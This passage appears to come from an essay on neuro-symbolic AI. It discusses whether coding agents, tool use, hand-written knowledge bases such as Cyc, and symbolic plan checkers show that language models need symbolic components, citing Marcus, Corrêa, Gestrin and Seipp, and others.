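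A coding agent is a hybrid whenever it runs the code it writes, in the sense that compilers and tests help solve the problem by finding errors that the model can then correct. This holds whatever the software around the model looks like. Counting the branch points in that software doesn't show whether the agent is a hybrid, because some of the rules only display text or ask the user for permission, which doesn't help solve a programming problem.

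Marcus's claim about the cause of the improvement is harder to defend, because he does not compare the same model with and without the symbolic parts. Corrêa and colleagues' results show that models can improve greatly without tools, from no tasks solved by GPT-3.5 to 205 by GPT-5. But the ARC-AGI-3 games showed that new software can also greatly raise the score of an unchanged model. Nobody has published an experiment that separates the two effects for Claude Code.

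In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue more carefully that AI needs more than scaling. They consider hybrids the most promising way to combine pattern recognition with reliable reasoning, especially where people need to understand and trust the results. They also describe the field as a "broad church". A broader definition makes successful hybrids easier to find, but each success then provides less evidence about which design to use.

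Marcus does not think adding symbolic parts is enough. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he describes a hybrid that used nearly 100 times less energy than a purely neural system, but notes that its developers built it for one specific purpose. He wants a general system that can work out what each problem requires.

### Do the symbols have to be inside the model?

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about structure within a network, so a model's success with Python is not direct evidence for or against it. Results without tools are more relevant. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 planning tasks in which the names were random strings, and other models won Olympiad gold by writing proofs in ordinary language. None of these models needed a separate symbolic planner or prover.

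These models may still have developed something like symbols in training, as McCoy and colleagues found for simpler tasks. But they may not be able to use everything they have learned. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to judge, from a model's internal numbers, whether a proposed answer to a planning question was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time on average, while the models' own judgements were right 50% of the time, so the models held some relevant information that they did not use in their answers.

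### Do people have to write the symbols?

Cyc, which Doug Lenat started in 1984, is the largest attempt to write knowledge by hand and now contains more than 25 million statements and rules. Many everyday rules, such as "people love their children", have exceptions. The robotics researcher Leslie Kaelbling told Scientific American that turning common sense into mathematics in this way was "almost surely a bad idea", although she uses symbolic methods where they help.

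Language models can now do some of this writing. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus reported that GPT-3's attempts to write in Cyc's language looked right at first but contained serious errors, including one that implied a date was touching a blue object. By 2026, the models in Gestrin and Seipp's experiment could write working planning heuristics in C++, even though public training data contained very little about the planner's programming interface.

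This work fits Sutton's essay better than Cyc does, because learning and search produced the symbolic code. People still wrote the planner, chose the training tasks and decided how to score the results. Gestrin and Seipp recommend having a language model plan directly for one-off tasks where guarantees matter less. For recurring tasks, a heuristic is more useful because the planner can reuse it with little extra computation.

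### Is a symbolic checker necessary?

Language models can now find valid plans without a checker, but a user may still need one to know whether a particular plan is valid. Corrêa and colleagues used a checker to discard the plans that broke a rule or missed the goal. Without one, a user would have to inspect hundreds of steps or risk using an invalid plan.

Voting, as in MAKER, can make errors very rare without a program to check the answers. It works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If a model makes the same mistake in 60% of its attempts, more votes make that mistake more likely to win. A checker rejects the mistake however often the model repeats it, provided that someone has stated the rules correctly.

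Programs cannot check some requirements exactly. Kambhampati and colleagues let language models judge matters such as style, while symbolic programs check the budget and the timetable. Other properties, such as whether a plan is the shortest possible, are exact but hard to check. Corrêa and colleagues know of no method that guarantees a shortest plan using only a language model, and they say symbolic planners still have a decisive advantage on tasks that require one.
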